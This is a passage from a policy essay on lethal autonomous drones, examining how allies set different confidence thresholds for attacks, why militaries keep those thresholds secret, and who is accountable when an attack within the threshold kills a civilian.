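Suppose two allies use the same drone, but one lets it attack at a confidence score of 0.90 and the other requires 0.95. Their joint headquarters has 100 possible targets with scores between these limits. The first country's drones can attack them at once, while the second country's must refer them all to a person. A headquarters short of time will tend to send the first country's drones, so the whole coalition ends up working to the lower limit. If the scores are accurate and average 0.925, seven or eight of the 100 attacks will be wrong.

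The second country may share the blame, especially if its own intelligence helped find the targets. It may also be unable to check the scores, because the first country's software is secret. The commander in Jefferies's scenario had this problem with an allied model.

Shared principles do little to stop allies from setting different limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed an American political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024, and NATO's members share a set of principles, but two countries can sincerely follow both and still choose limits of 0.90 and 0.95. Allies could agree to use the strictest limit among them whenever they work together, but that would let one cautious government slow down the others, and governments that disagree about how much doubt the law allows would find it hard to accept. It would be easier to agree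 that every recommendation must list the model, the test behind its score and the limit of the country that supplied it, so that an officer would at least know which standard applied.

### Secrecy

American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, let alone what certainty they would require. Just Security has found no reports that the country has deployed offensive weapons of this kind, and no official statement that it hasn't.

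Militaries have good reasons to keep a limit secret. An enemy who had captured a drone and knew that it attacked at 0.95 could add netting to its launchers until they scored 0.94. The drone would then refer every launcher to analysts, and the enemy could overload them with cases. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a wrongful attack came from a bad limit, a badly calibrated score or an officer who ignored the limit and the score.

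The Pentagon must report to Congress's defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't require the reports to include limits and error rates, but the committees could ask for them. This is a useful check, though legislators can't easily consult outside statisticians about classified figures, and people abroad who lost relatives in an attack can't see the figures at all.

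The armed forces could publish more without helping an enemy much. The method for calculating a limit and the number of mistaken attacks in the previous year are both less sensitive than the limit itself. A government that had just made a serious mistake would still be tempted to delay, as the Pentagon has with its investigation of Minab.

### Who answers for an error inside the limit

Suppose a drone attacks a lorry that scored 0.96, above the limit of 0.95, and the driver was a farmer. The operator followed the procedure, the commander used an approved weapon, the officials approved it after proper tests, and the engineers delivered what the contract required. A limit of 0.95 allows for such mistakes, so the attack doesn't prove that anyone did their job badly.

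The UN draft says responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. A defence official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". Neither statement identifies who in the chain is accountable for the choice of 0.95. Just Security finds it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if drones then unlawfully hunted down scattered vehicles.

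States disagree about whether this is a gap in the law. ThePrint reports that Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN talks, described the argument that new rules are needed to close "supposed accountability gaps", since the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines. Those who doubt there is a gap have a point about states, because a country is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program chose the target. It can apologise and pay compensation without finding anyone guilty. Punishing an individual is harder, because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and nobody in the example meant to kill a farmer.

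Records can help investigators tell whether mistakes came from chance or from a badly set limit. If a weapon makes 1,000 attacks that should each be right 98 per cent of the time, about 20 mistakes would be normal. If investigators find 40, and the mistakes were independent, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The scores were wrong or the conditions had changed, and investigators should question the people who tested the weapon and kept it in service, not the operators of the 40 drones. If most of the 40 mistakes happened on one day because of one new decoy, the testers may have done nothing wrong, and investigators should ask instead how quickly someone noticed and stopped the attacks.

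An army could make this work by having a named official sign off on each limit, the number of mistakes the army expects, and the number at which it will withdraw the weapon. The signature would give investigators someone to start with. It would not make the official criminally liable for each death, and it would be of little use if the official had moved to another post or if nobody counted the mistakes. The government would also have to write down in advance how many people it was prepared to kill by mistake, which may be the main reason no government has published such a figure.
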